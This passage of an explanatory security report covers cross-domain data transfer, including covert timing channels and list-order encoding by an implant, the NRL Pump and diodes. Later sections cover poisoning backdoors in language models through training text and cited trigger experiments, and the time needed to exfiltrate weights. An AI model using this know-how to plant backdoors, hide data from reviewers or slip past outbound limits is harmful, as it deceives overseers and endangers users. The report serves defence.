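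Fewer test files would still be enough to measure how often reviewers miss secrets. The ministry can't work this out from actual leaks, because leaks can go undiscovered. If reviewers missed 15 of 50 test files, the estimated miss rate would be 30%, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The fake secrets in the test files would have to be similar to real ones and about as hard to spot, and the system would have to stop any approved test files from leaving the network.

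## Can an attacker use one direction to attack through the other?

Attackers can steal the ministry's secrets without an accomplice to carry them out. They can send in malware that collects the secrets, which the ministry's own exports can then take to the office network. Imports can therefore threaten the confidentiality of the Secret network. The Australian Cyber Security Centre lists this combination as a separate threat, alongside malware that does damage inside the network and leaks that start there.

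### An implant with no connection of its own

Suppose an attacker controls a computer on the office network and hides an implant in a file that an analyst imports. On the Secret network, the implant searches for reports about a certain port and finds an informant's name. It has no connection to the attacker, but it can alter files that staff are preparing to export. An officer is writing an unclassified list of 30 ships, and the implant reorders the list to encode the name. Thirty ships can be listed in about 2.7 × 10³² different orders, enough to encode 107 bits, or 21 letters. The reviewer finds nothing secret in the list, and the release authority approves it. On the office network, the attacker's software reads the order and recovers the name.

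Everyone at the ministry has acted honestly. Splitting an export between several people forces a human thief to find an accomplice, but the implant doesn't need one because it runs with the permissions of whoever uses the infected computer. A digital signature would expose a change made after the release authority signed the file, but not one made before. If the implant controls the reviewer's computer, it could show her a clean version and submit another. The Australian centre therefore wants the release process to check where on the high side the data came from and whether the filters it passed through are intact.

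Import checks protect secrets because they can stop the implant before it has anything to send. If import checks miss 5% of implants and export checks miss 40% of hidden messages, an implant that tries to send one message has a 2% chance of getting in and getting the message out. Once inside, though, it can try again with the next export. Over five independent attempts, it has a 92% chance (1 − 0.6⁵) of getting at least one message out, so the whole attack succeeds 4.6% of the time. Halving the export miss rate would reduce that to 3.4%, while halving the import miss rate would reduce it to 2.3%. The attacker can retry imports too, but each failure risks alerting the ministry.

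Exports can also help an attacker prepare the next import. GoldenDealer, the malware at the embassy in Belarus, sent out a description of the isolated computer before the attackers supplied programs to run on it. An error message could help too. If the cross-domain solution tells a user on the office network that it blocked a PDF because of a script on page 3, an attacker who sees the message learns what to remove. The Australian centre wants low-side users to get no such feedback when a transfer fails. But then honest users won't know how to fix a blocked file either, and may look for a way round the system.

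### Four arrangements

The table shows what people could do under four arrangements if every check on the permitted transfers failed. An insider here is someone with a login on the high side.

| Permitted transfers | Outside attacker | Insider |
|---|---|---|
| None | Can tamper with equipment before delivery, or recruit an insider | Can sabotage systems, memorise secrets or smuggle out media |
| Import only | Can send in malware that destroys or corrupts data, but gets no reply through the link | Can also bring in malicious tools, but has to take secrets out some other way |
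| Export only | Can read whatever reaches the low side, but can't send in malware or commands | Can also hide secrets in exports |
| Both | Can send in an implant, receive what it finds and send it new instructions | Can also exchange messages with an accomplice outside |

An attacker can sabotage a network even if no data can leave it, because software can wreck a machine without sending data out. But the attacker can't get a description of the equipment from the network, so they must learn about it some other way and build the attack to run without help. They can still send in new instructions, though they may have to guess whether the last ones worked unless the damage is visible from outside, as with a power cut.

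Secrets can leak from a network even if nothing can enter it, because a leak doesn't require a break-in. An officer may export the wrong file, or an insider may hide secret data in a file that is meant to be exported. The network may also have contained an implant from the start. The Australian centre lists people who interfere with equipment during its design, manufacture or delivery among the threats. Such an implant could send secrets out through the export link, but the attacker could not use that link to change the implant's instructions.

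Few networks stay in one of the middle rows all the time. A power plant with an outward diode belongs in the "export only" row until an engineer carries in a software update on a USB stick. Data may also come in over a connection meant for sending it out. *How to Apply the NCSC/CISA 2026 Guidance*, by Waterfall Security, which sells one-way gateways, describes the British and American advice for industrial networks as "push-only", meaning that the plant sends data out and accepts no unsolicited connections. But if the plant pushes the data over an ordinary network connection, replies still come back in.

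### Acknowledgements travel backwards

Most network protocols are designed for two-way communication. Under TCP, which carries most web and email traffic, the receiver confirms what has arrived, and the sender resends anything unconfirmed. Story and den Besten had problems with their home-made diode even before they sent any data through it, because it allowed no return signal. Their sending device would not start its link without an incoming signal, so they looped some of its own light back to it. They also had to enter the receiver's address by hand, because computers normally find each other's addresses by sending a request and waiting for a reply.

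These confirmations, or acknowledgements, can leak information through an import link, though an organisation might allow them because they seem harmless. Kang, Moore and Moskowitz (1997) explain the problem in *Design and Assurance Strategy for the NRL Pump*. The policy lets information flow from the low side to the high side but not back, yet programs on the low side need acknowledgements to recover from failures. Even if an acknowledgement only identifies the last message received, the high side still decides when to send it, and the delay can carry information.

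For example, an implant on the Secret network could confirm a message after 0.1 seconds to send a 0 and after 0.3 seconds to send a 1. If 0s and 1s are equally common, a bit takes 0.2 seconds on average. The implant could send a 20-letter name in 20 seconds and a ten-kilobyte document in about four and a half hours. The attacker's program on the office network only has to send a steady stream of ordinary messages and time the confirmations. A content filter would not detect the leak, because the data is in the timing of the confirmations rather than their content.

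In practice the channel would be slower, because the implant would have to use longer delays or repeat its message to overcome noise. *A Pattern-based Survey and Categorization of Network Covert Channel Techniques* (2014) notes that timing channels are always noisy, since network conditions also affect when a message arrives. The survey traces a channel based on the timing of acknowledgements to Wolf's 1989 work, so designers have known about the problem for decades. Kang and colleagues note that similar channels have carried significant amounts of data in real systems, and that an attacker with no other way out will use whatever remains.

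### The Pump

The US Naval Research Laboratory addressed this problem with a device called the Pump, which Kang and Moskowitz introduced in 1993 and later extended to networks. It sits between the two sides and stores each message from Low in a buffer that survives a power failure. The Pump then sends Low the acknowledgement itself, instead of leaving that to High. Separately, it forwards the message to High and waits for High to confirm it.

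The Pump delays each acknowledgement by a random amount based on a moving average of High's recent activity. This slows Low down to roughly High's pace without revealing how long High took over any particular message. If the Pump instead acknowledged every message immediately, the acknowledgements would reveal nothing about High as long as the buffer had room. But if High were slower than Low, the buffer would fill up, and Low would detect that the Pump had stopped accepting messages.

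Suppose the average covers the last ten messages, and High normally takes 0.1 seconds per message. If the implant takes 0.3 seconds on one message, the average rises to 0.12 seconds, a change small enough for the randomness to hide. The implant can still signal by staying slow for longer. After ten slow messages the average reaches 0.3 seconds, and after ten more the accomplice can be fairly sure that the delays have grown. At 20 messages per bit, the implant would need about seven minutes to send the name and nearly four days to send the document. These figures are illustrative, since the real capacity depends on how the administrators set the Pump.

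*Covert channel detection using Information Theory* (2011) likewise concludes that the Pump reduces the channel's capacity but doesn't close it, and adds that honest users wait longer. Kang and colleagues describe the Pump as limiting the channel without constraining throughput. Both descriptions can be true, because each message may wait longer for its acknowledgement while Low can still send as many messages an hour as High can process.

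Researchers have modelled the trade-off between security and speed. In *Verification and Control of Partially Observable Probabilistic Real-Time Systems* (2015), High holds a secret bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1. Low sends messages and guesses the bit from the timing of the acknowledgements. Security is measured by the highest probability that Low can guess correctly, where 50% would mean that the timing revealed nothing. The model compares this probability with the expected time to send all the messages. *Directed information and the NRL network pump* (Gorantla, Kadloor and colleagues, 2010) instead treats the Pump as a communication system with feedback.

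The Pump suits only programs that need very little information from the other side. Kang and colleagues planned to use it to copy updates from a low database to a high one, which requires only confirmation of receipt. The Pump would not let an analyst on the Secret network search an office database, because her search terms would have to go from high to low. Administrators also have to decide in advance which programs may connect, because malware could otherwise test which high programs existed. By 1997, Kang and colleagues had analysed the Pump in normal operation but had not yet studied how it started connections or recovered from errors. Those processes might reveal other information, such as the number of active connections.

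### What a diode gives up

A diode removes all acknowledgements. No setting or software flaw can restore them, whereas the Pump's protection depends on its software working correctly. But without them, the sender can't confirm that a message arrived.

Story and den Besten studied how to cope with this. In their tests, 99.99% of lost packets were lost because the receiving program processed them too slowly. Having a separate part of that program save the data helped more than sending more slowly, which sometimes made transfers less reliable. The sender can also transmit everything more than once, or add error-correcting data from which the receiver can rebuild missing packets. Story and den Besten achieved reliable transfers with such measures, but the sender still had no proof that any particular file had arrived. This matters little for a weather report that the office resends every hour,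 but more for a database copy, in which one missing update can make later entries wrong.

If an organisation restores the confirmations by another route, an implant can use them to leak data. Suppose the ministry imports 100 files an hour through a diode, and the Secret network exports an hourly list that marks each file as received or missing. Sending the list exactly on the hour removes the timing channel, but an implant could still falsely mark some files as missing. The 100 marks can carry 100 bits, enough for the informant's name, so the list needs the same scrutiny as any other export. The Pump is less exposed to this attack because its acknowledgement means only that the Pump itself has stored the message. High can influence the delay of the acknowledgement but can't falsely mark a message as missing.

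A diode doesn't inspect the data it carries, so the Australian centre warns against installing one without other security enforcement. Its designs surround the diode with software that checks and converts the data. Some designs use two diodes in a row, pointing the same way, with an inspection zone between them. If a hostile file takes over the software in that zone, the first diode stops that software from sending data back to the sender.

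A diode also does nothing to stop data moving over other cables. Story and den Besten connected their two test computers with an ordinary two-way cable as well as the diode, so that one could control the other during the experiment. This was harmless in a laboratory, but on a real network a forgotten two-way maintenance cable would let an attacker bypass the diode.

### Separate import and export paths

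The Secret network must both import and export data, so it belongs in the table's last row and would normally have a separate path for each direction. *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024) presents separate import and export flows, each made one-way by hardware, as a way to meet the British principles of the time, though it is a brochure from Everfox, which sells such equipment.

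Separating the import and export paths has two advantages besides letting the filters specialise. Neither path needs a reply, so an implant has no acknowledgements to delay. And a malicious import that takes over an import filter doesn't also gain control of exports, as it might if one machine filtered both. The Australian centre adds that filters for complex files should restart from a clean state between sessions, so that a hijack doesn't carry over to the next session.

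However, two diodes pointing in opposite directions still make a two-way connection. The implant with the list of ships comes in through one and sends the name out through the other, while both diodes work as designed. Separate paths force the attacker to get past two sets of filters and wait for a suitable export. But they may also make the attack harder to notice if different teams watch the two paths, because neither team sees both the ordinary-looking PDF that brings the implant in and the ordinary-looking list that carries the name out days later.

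### A third network

Suppose the ministry also exports reports from the Secret network to an ally's network, which sends a daily summary to the ministry's office network. An officer mistakenly includes the informant's name in a report to the ally, and that evening's summary carries the name to the office network, although the Secret network sent nothing there directly. The Australian centre calls links between networks like these cascaded connections and wants owners to identify and reduce the risk from them.

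*Using Architecture to Reason About Information Security* (Chong and van der Meyden, 2014) provides a precise notation for this problem. In it, u ↣ v means that information may flow from domain u to domain v. The relation need not be transitive, so u ↣ v and v ↣ w don't imply u ↣ w. The ministry's policy contains S ↣ A and A ↣ O, but not S ↣ O, where S is the Secret network, A is the ally's network and O is the office network.

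This only forbids S from sending to O directly. Under Chong and van der Meyden's definition, when A acts, O may learn anything A was allowed to know, including what A learned from S. The ally can therefore forward the informant's name without breaking the policy. To prevent this, Chong and van der Meyden attach a filter function to an arrow that limits what may pass along it. The ministry could require, for example, that A send O only ship names and dates.

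If the trusted parts of a system meet such conditions, Chong and van der Meyden can prove properties of the whole system from its plan. But their model is asynchronous, which means a domain can detect changes in what it observes but not how long it waited for them. Such a proof would therefore not by itself rule out a channel in the timing of acknowledgements.

A third network can also complete a loop. Suppose diodes carry data from an office network to a Secret network, from the Secret network to an ally's network, and from the ally's network back to the office. An attacker on the office network can send an implant into the Secret network and receive the data it collects through the ally's network. The Secret network therefore doesn't belong in the "import only" row, even though nothing can return through the first diode. The right row depends on all of a network's connections, including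 those that other organisations control.

### Britain's move to whole data flows

The older British guidance dealt with such systems in smaller pieces. It had 13 principles, each describing a protection against one type of attack, according to UKAuthority's *NCSC publishes principles for cross domain security*. It also included design patterns (ready-made designs for common problems) for import and export, which the NCSC is now retiring. Crowther noted in *How NCSC thinks about security architecture* that the agency's staff often worked on unique systems, for which they relied on principles instead of patterns.

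The NCSC's 2026 guidance starts from the data flows an organisation needs and the risks along them. According to *Cyber security* (2026), a summary by the law firm Osborne Clarke, six design principles replace the old ones, which the NCSC no longer recommends for new end-to-end architectures. Digital Watch reports that the old principles will remain part of the NCSC's method for assessing products in the medium term.

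The new approach covers document imports, but also video calls and requests to services on other networks, which are hard to divide by direction. Suppose an analyst on the Secret network asks a weather service on the office network for forecasts at three places on the coast. The forecasts are an import, and filters can check them for malware. But the request is an export, and the three places may reveal where an operation will happen. Following the whole flow forces a designer to examine the request, which someone designing only the import might never do.

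An organisation that follows the whole flow still needs the separate checks. The forecasts must pass through import filters, and someone or something must judge whether the request discloses a secret. An engineer can confirm that a diode is one-way by looking at the fibre, but assessing the whole flow requires a reliable map of every connection, which many owners may not have. In TechRadar's *Rethinking secure file transfer for a cross-domain world*, an executive of the security company OPSWAT quotes the NCSC's warning that systems are now connected "in ways their designers never anticipated".

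## What enters an isolated AI training environment, and what can it carry?

A company that trains AI models on an isolated network has the same two problems as the ministry, but it imports far more. Its main secret is the model weights, the numbers learned in training, because anyone who copies them has the model. To produce them, the company must first import a large amount of text, much of it from the public web, along with software and chips from many suppliers.

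### An air-gapped network with enclaves inside it

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for such a network. It is a preliminary draft (version 0.1) from a non-profit task force. "SL5" stands for Security Level 5, the highest of five levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND. A system at this level could plausibly withstand the top-priority operations of the world's most capable states. The draft compares such an operation to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Current best practice at AI companies does not reach that level, according to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The task force wants companies to have the option of reaching it by 2028 or 2029, so the draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings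 and chips.

The outer part of the design is an air-gapped network on which the company develops, trains and uses its models. It may span several sites joined by encrypted links. It contains Weight Enclaves, smaller networks that hold the weights and the machines that work with them directly. Each enclave occupies a single site, has an outbound limit (a hard cap on how much data can leave in a given time), and runs only code that the company has tested and signed. Nobody may write and run code interactively in an enclave. Researchers work in the outer network, as do AI models that run their own experiments. Code that no person has fully reviewed may run in the outer network, on confined machines with few privileges.

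The outer network is therefore the high side when data arrives from the internet and the low side when data moves from it into an enclave. A software package going into an enclave has to pass two sets of import checks.

At the outer boundary, all external data first goes into a staging area physically separate from the internal systems. Automated detectors screen it there, and whatever they flag stays in quarantine until a person decides what to do with it. If the detectors flag too much, the company may review only a sample. It must also record which detector version screened which data, so that it can rescreen old data when detectors improve. The draft counts hostile training data as a form of malicious code, but says the best available detectors are not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

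### What has to come in

By a common rule of thumb, a model with a trillion weights needs about 20 trillion tokens of training text, or 20 per weight (a token is a word or part of a word). At roughly four bytes per token, the text fills 80 terabytes. The finished weights, at two bytes each, take up only 2 terabytes. The other sizes and the rates of change in the table are rough estimates and would vary between companies.

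| Import | Rough size | How often it changes | Harm it can carry | Main import check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 80 terabytes | A large batch for each new model, smaller ones in between | Examples that teach the model to misbehave | Screening in the staging area, records of origin |
| Code and packages | Megabytes to gigabytes each | Daily | Malicious code, accidental flaws | Malware scan and testing, then the company's signature before entry to an enclave |
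| Existing weights | Gigabytes to terabytes | Every few weeks or months | Code that runs on loading, hidden behaviour in the weights | Conversion to a format that holds only numbers, tests of the model |
| Firmware | Megabytes | A few times a year | An implant beneath the operating system | Manufacturer's signature, which the chip verifies |
| Security patches | Megabytes to gigabytes | Weekly or monthly | A tampered update | Supplier's signature, malware scan, sandbox |

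The first of these imports is too large for people to read. Twenty trillion tokens are about 15 trillion words. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year gets through 30 million words, so reading all of it in one year would take 500,000 people.

Firmware, the software built into a device, is small, but the rest of the machine depends on it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) points to the controllers that let administrators manage servers remotely. An attacker who takes over the network these controllers use may be able to spread across the whole cluster. Because only a few companies make AI hardware, buyers have little power to demand better security. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips to reject any firmware without the manufacturer's signature, even if an attacker controls the computer around the chip. They also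 want buyers to test a sample of chips for this before accepting delivery. Requiring a signature doesn't protect the chips if an attacker has stolen the signing key, as happened with Stuxnet.

Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists deliberate tampering with the supply of machine-learning software among the attacks specific to AI. The company relies on the same checks for code and patches as the ministry does. It can't simplify a program either, so the same gaps remain.

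### Model files that run code

A company may import existing weights to compare them with its own model or to build on them. A weights file should be a long list of numbers, but some formats can also hold instructions. The best known is pickle, which Python programmers use to save almost any kind of object. Python rebuilds the object by following instructions in the file, some of which call a function with arguments also taken from the file. In a legitimate file, the function assembles a table of numbers. An attacker can replace it with one that runs a system command as soon as an engineer loads the file, and the model may still work normally afterwards.

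Like a macro in an Office document, this attack misuses a feature that works as designed. PyTorch, a widely used training program, now blocks most such function calls by default, although a flaw in its loader could still let one through. It is safer to accept only formats that have no place for instructions. One such format, Safetensors, has a short header with the name, shape and number type of each table, followed by the numbers. A schema check can confirm, for instance, that a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers at two bytes each takes up exactly 33,554,432 bytes. If a model exists only as a pickle file, an engineer can load it on a disposable machine in the staging area, save the numbers in the safer format and wipe the machine.

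Converting the model removes the hostile instructions but leaves every number unchanged. If somebody trained the original model to misbehave when it receives a certain signal, the converted model will do the same.

### Valid text as an attack

Misbehaviour of this kind can also get into a company's own model through its training data. In data poisoning, an attacker plants examples in the data so that the trained model misbehaves. The aim is often a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A poisoned document is valid text and exploits no software flaw, so it passes malware scans and format checks. Converting a PDF to plain text would remove most attacks hidden in the file, but not poisoning, because the harmful content is in the wording, which the conversion preserves.

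*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reports a test of how many poisoned documents an attacker needs. The researchers, from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. They also gave some of the smaller models half or double the usual amount of clean text, and ran every combination three times, which made 72 models. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and random gibberish. The attack succeeded if the finished model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

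Poisoning worked on models of every size with 250 documents, but 100 were not enough. The effect was measured by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of 50 is noticeable, and the trigger raised it by more than 200. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but poisoning it took no more documents. The 250 documents made up 420,000 of its 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which for this model would have been about 155,000 documents of the same length.

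The behaviour was simple, however, and the leading models are much larger than 13 billion weights. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives post-training, the later stages in which a company turns a raw model into a useful assistant. In a separate experiment, they planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened it. In its account of the study, Anthropic adds that earlier researchers found it harder to plant more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code.

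A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, addressed both gaps. They poisoned 0.1% of the initial training text of models with up to 4 billion weights, then used clean data to train the models as agents that carry out tasks by running commands. The poisoned text was meant to make the models download and run an attacker's program when they saw a trigger, a file path containing a certain company's name. The backdoor survived the clean training. The largest model produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test requests with the trigger, compared with 13.1% for the smallest, which had 600 million weights. Without the trigger, the agents almost never produced the command, and they matched clean models on tests of ability, so an ordinary evaluation would not have revealed the backdoor.

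The 92.7% partly reflects the number of attempts. If each attempt had only an 8% chance of producing the command, at least one of 32 would produce it 93% of the time. Hu and colleagues also used far more poisoned documents, roughly 500,000. With a different trigger, a rare string of characters, the share of requests that produced the command fell from 20% to 1.4% when they cut the number of documents to 2,500. An attacker who wants a harmful action may therefore need many more than 250 documents.

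The documents also have to reach the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examines one route, website comment sections. Graf and colleagues found comments on 3.4% of the web pages they sampled. When they replaced real comments with poison in copies of those pages, 71.9% of the poison survived the conversion from web page to plain text, and 5.5% of that survived the filters for low-quality pages. At these rates, about 0.13% of attempts would succeed, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the data. A program that posts comments automatically could do this, but Graf and colleagues only simulated the attack, and real websites may block such programs.

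### Number or share?

If the number of poisoned examples decides whether an attack works, a company can't protect itself by adding clean data. *SilentCall* (2026) supports this for fine-tuning, the shorter training on selected examples that follows the main run. In 161 runs with a model of 4 billion weights and 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the training data. Clean data helped keep the backdoor hidden. Models trained on more poisoned than clean examples tended to misbehave even without the trigger, which made them easy to catch.

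In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found the opposite for another kind of poison. They instructed a model to love a certain country, person or religion, then had it write short, harmless-looking answers. Models trained on those answers picked up the same preference, even after filters had removed every visible reference to it. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 examples worked about as well as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000, so doubling the number of poisoned examples made little difference when the clean data doubled too.

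The two results are probably compatible. Clean text hardly ever contains a rare trigger, so training on it does little to change how the model responds to one. A general preference isn't tied to a trigger, so ordinary examples can dilute it. Graf and colleagues' training experiments fit this explanation. Their poison favoured one brand over another, with no trigger. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, it raised the preference for that brand by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points of that increase remained after clean fine-tuning.

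An attacker who only wants to make a model worse also seems to need a large share of the data. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted part of the training text at random and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. This damage grew roughly as C·εᵃ, where ε is the poisoned share, and C and a depended on the model's size and how long it had trained. They did not test backdoors. For a company that trains on trillions of tokens, this sabotage is less worrying than a backdoor because it takes more poison and shows up in ordinary tests.

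### Harm that enters by import and acts after export

The malware that reached the embassy and the centrifuges acted on the network it had entered. A poisoned document has no effect on the training network that an administrator could notice, because it only shifts the weights slightly, as every other document does. The harm occurs after the company releases the model, when the trigger appears on a customer's computer. Hu and colleagues tested an attack in which, even after the release, the attacker could change the program to be downloaded without touching the model again.

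As with the implant that reordered the list of ships, the attacker needs no accomplice, because the company itself brings in the poisoned data and releases the model containing the backdoor. A limit on outbound data can stop a thief from copying the weights, but it doesn't apply to a release the company has approved.

A model backdoored through its training text does not fit the usual division of labour, in which import checks protect integrity and export checks protect confidentiality. A release authority who checks only for secrets may correctly find none and still release a backdoor. In Biba's terms, the company has accepted unreliable text into a high-integrity system, and its customers trust the model because it came from that system. Someone therefore also has to check the model's integrity before release, by asking whether it is safe to run.

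Some attacks may do harm inside the isolated network without sending anything out. Thiergart and colleagues expect companies to use their models for research there, and they name sabotaged research and stolen weights as possible results of a successful attack. The command that Hu and colleagues planted would fail in such a network because it has no route to the attacker's server. A backdoor that inserted a subtle flaw into the company's own code would not need that route. Hu and colleagues leave open whether an attacker can plant behaviour that complex as durably as a fixed command.

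### Records of origin, signatures and filters

A provenance record states where a piece of data came from, who collected it and when. It can include a hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file is altered. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, and Graf and colleagues cite earlier research in which attackers could buy expired addresses and put new content there. Including a hash for each page in the list would stop this attack, because the new content would not match the hash.

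The organisation that collects web pages could also sign its whole collection, but the signature would cover a poisoned comment along with the article above it. Signatures are more useful for code, where the company can decide which suppliers to trust, than for text written by millions of strangers. Graf and colleagues suggest other ways to use what is known about a page's origin. A company could strip out comments, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, or look for text that appeared between two visits to the same page. Removing comments would lose little training text, though an attacker could set up websites instead.

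Provenance is easier to establish for fine-tuning data because there is much less of it and it often comes from the company's own staff or contractors. A reliable record of which model wrote the answers, and under what instructions, would also reveal the poisoning attack that Draganov and colleagues studied, which can't be detected from the text itself.

Filters have done well against known attacks. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines how each example would change a model's weights, since poisoned examples tend to push them in more directions at once than harmless ones do. The filter caught every poisoned example in four fine-tuning datasets under four types of attack, but on one dataset, more than 40% of the examples it flagged were harmless. It takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example. At 20 milliseconds each, 20 billion documents would take one machine almost 13 years,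 or 1,000 machines about five days, so computing time need not rule it out. However, Zhao and colleagues tested the filter on questions and answers, and web pages are much more varied.

*TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for image-text pairs that caught 98.4% of the poison on average and wrongly flagged 5.4% of the clean data. A web-text filter that did equally well on those 20 billion documents would discard about 1.1 billion harmless ones. The ministry could never accept such losses among its exports, because somebody needs each file, but a company can train on the remaining 95%. The 1.6% of poison that the filter misses is the bigger problem. To get 250 documents through, an attacker would have to plant about 15,600, which is more work but still feasible.

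The attacker can also design the poison to get past defences. Draganov and colleagues told a language model exactly how their attack worked and had it filter the data, and separately had a model reword every answer. Neither reliably stopped the attack, nor did the other defences they tried on the data, 11 in all. However, most of their datasets consisted entirely of poisoned examples, which few attackers could arrange. When Graf and colleagues tried rewording, it removed the gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims, because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning.

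Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to choose the poison first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the model. An isolated network suits this kind of inspection because the imported copy doesn't change, and the company can use the records that Thiergart and colleagues ask for to work out what to screen again when somebody publishes a new attack. If the company finds poison after training, though, it may have to train the model again, because deleting the poisoned document doesn't remove its effect from the weights.

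The company that trained the model can also test the finished version. Draganov and colleagues found that such tests sometimes revealed their attack, but less often when the behaviour depended on a password. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to monitor what the agent does in use. Whatever the trigger, the agent has to issue the malicious command before it can do harm, and software can block the command or ask a person to confirm it. That check runs on the customer's computer, where the company may be unable to control it.

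## What leaves an isolated AI training environment, and what can be checked?

A company that trains a model in a Weight Enclave, the inner network that holds the weights, still has to let some data out. Researchers in the outer network need to know how training is going, and the company may want to run the finished model at another site. Most of what leaves during training is much smaller than the weights. A hard cap on the amount of outgoing data can therefore protect the weights without anyone having to judge what the data means, which is the hardest part of most export checks. However, the cap doesn't protect secrets small enough to fit within it.

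### Outputs by size and sensitivity

Suppose 10,000 chips are training a model with a trillion weights. Every ten seconds the run reports 20 metrics of four bytes each, such as how well the model predicts text. Each chip also writes 100 bytes a second of logs, which record settings, errors and temperatures. The company periodically saves a checkpoint, a snapshot from which it can resume the run after a crash. A checkpoint includes extra numbers that the training software needs, so it can be several times larger than the final weights.

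The finished model also produces responses. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an average user of a public text service generates ten pages a day, or about 30 kilobytes. The other sizes in the table are rough estimates.

| Output | Rough size | What it can disclose | Can a person review it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metrics | 0.7 megabytes a day | Length and progress of the run | Yes, as charts or summaries |
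| Logs | 86 gigabytes a day | Settings, file names, fragments of training text | Only samples or summaries |
| Research results | Kilobytes to megabytes each | Methods that a competitor could copy | Yes, with knowledge of what is secret |
| Model responses | 30 kilobytes of text per user per day | Anything the model has learned | One at a time, but not in bulk |
| Checkpoints | Up to about 12 terabytes each | Nearly everything the final weights can | No |
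| Final weights | 2 terabytes | The whole model | No |

Metrics are the easiest outputs to check. Each is a number in a fixed field, so software can confirm the format. Rounding the numbers leaves less room for hidden data.

Logs are too long to read and too irregular for a strict format. The company can keep them in the enclave and release only error counts and short alerts. But a researcher who needs more detail would then have to get a signed program into the enclave to search the logs, so a search that would have taken ten minutes could take a day.

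A research result may take only a few minutes to read, but it can be the most sensitive output for its size, because one page may describe the change that made the new model better than the last. The reviewer has to know which methods the company keeps secret, just as the warship contractor's reviewer had to know that the ship's top speed was Secret.

### Approving a file that nobody can read

A reviewer can't check a model's weights by reading them. Reading a trillion weights at one a second would take about 32,000 years, and a single weight has no meaning by itself. Under the American manual for contractors, anything a reviewer can't make sense of stays classified, so nobody could clear weights for a less sensitive network, only for another network that is allowed to hold them. The people who approve the transfer therefore have to check which file it is, where it is going and who has authorised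 it.

The company can compute a hash of the weights when training ends and have the release authority sign it. The transfer agent then checks that the copy has the same hash, which stops someone from getting approval for a small test model and sending the main one instead. But a matching hash doesn't show that the approved weights are free of backdoors.

Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips at the destination to prove cryptographically what they are and which firmware they run before anyone sends them sensitive data. If the company encrypts the weights so that only those chips can decrypt them, nobody else who receives a copy can use it.

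Thiergart and colleagues also require two people to authorise operations on the weights, at least one of them from the most thoroughly vetted staff. In May 2025 Anthropic described a similar system it already used. An employee who needs access to weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time. The permission expires automatically. A physical key is harder to borrow than the credentials Snowden got from his colleagues.

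None of these checks examines what the model has learned. A language model can sometimes repeat passages of its training text word for word, especially passages that appeared many times, so its weights can carry memorised training data. If the ministry trained a model on its intelligence reports, the weights might effectively contain the informant's name, even though searching the file for that name would find nothing.

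Testers could give the model the opening words of sensitive documents and see whether it continues them. This can prove that the model memorised something, but it can't rule out memorisation, because nobody can try every prompt. It is safer to remove sensitive data before training, or to classify the weights at least as highly as the most sensitive data used to train them.

Someone with access to the weights can also learn some of the methods the company used to create them, as Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report on protecting research secrets.

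### How long the weights would take to leave

The shortest time in which a thief could get the weights out through an outbound limit, in seconds, is

T = N × b / (c × R)

where N is the number of weights (also called parameters), b is the number of bits that store each weight, c is the factor by which the thief can compress the file, and R is the limit in bits per second. A trillion weights at 16 bits each make 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. The table shows how long they would take to leave.

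| Outbound limit | No compression (c = 1) | c = 10 | c = 100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 Gbit/s | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes | 2.7 minutes |
| 1 Mbit/s | 185 days | 18.5 days | 1.9 days |
| 10 kbit/s | 51 years | 5.1 years | 185 days |
| 1 kbit/s | 507 years | 51 years | 5.1 years |

These are minimum times, because they assume the thief uses all the outbound capacity, leaving none for the company's own traffic. Compressing the data tenfold has the same effect as raising the limit tenfold, so a company that ignores compression will set its limit too high.

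Smaller models take less time to copy out at a given data rate. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, calculates that 70 billion weights at 8 bits each would take over three years to send at 5 kbit/s, but less than a week at 1 Mbit/s. A data-rate limit that suits the company's largest model may therefore give little protection to a small one that is also valuable.

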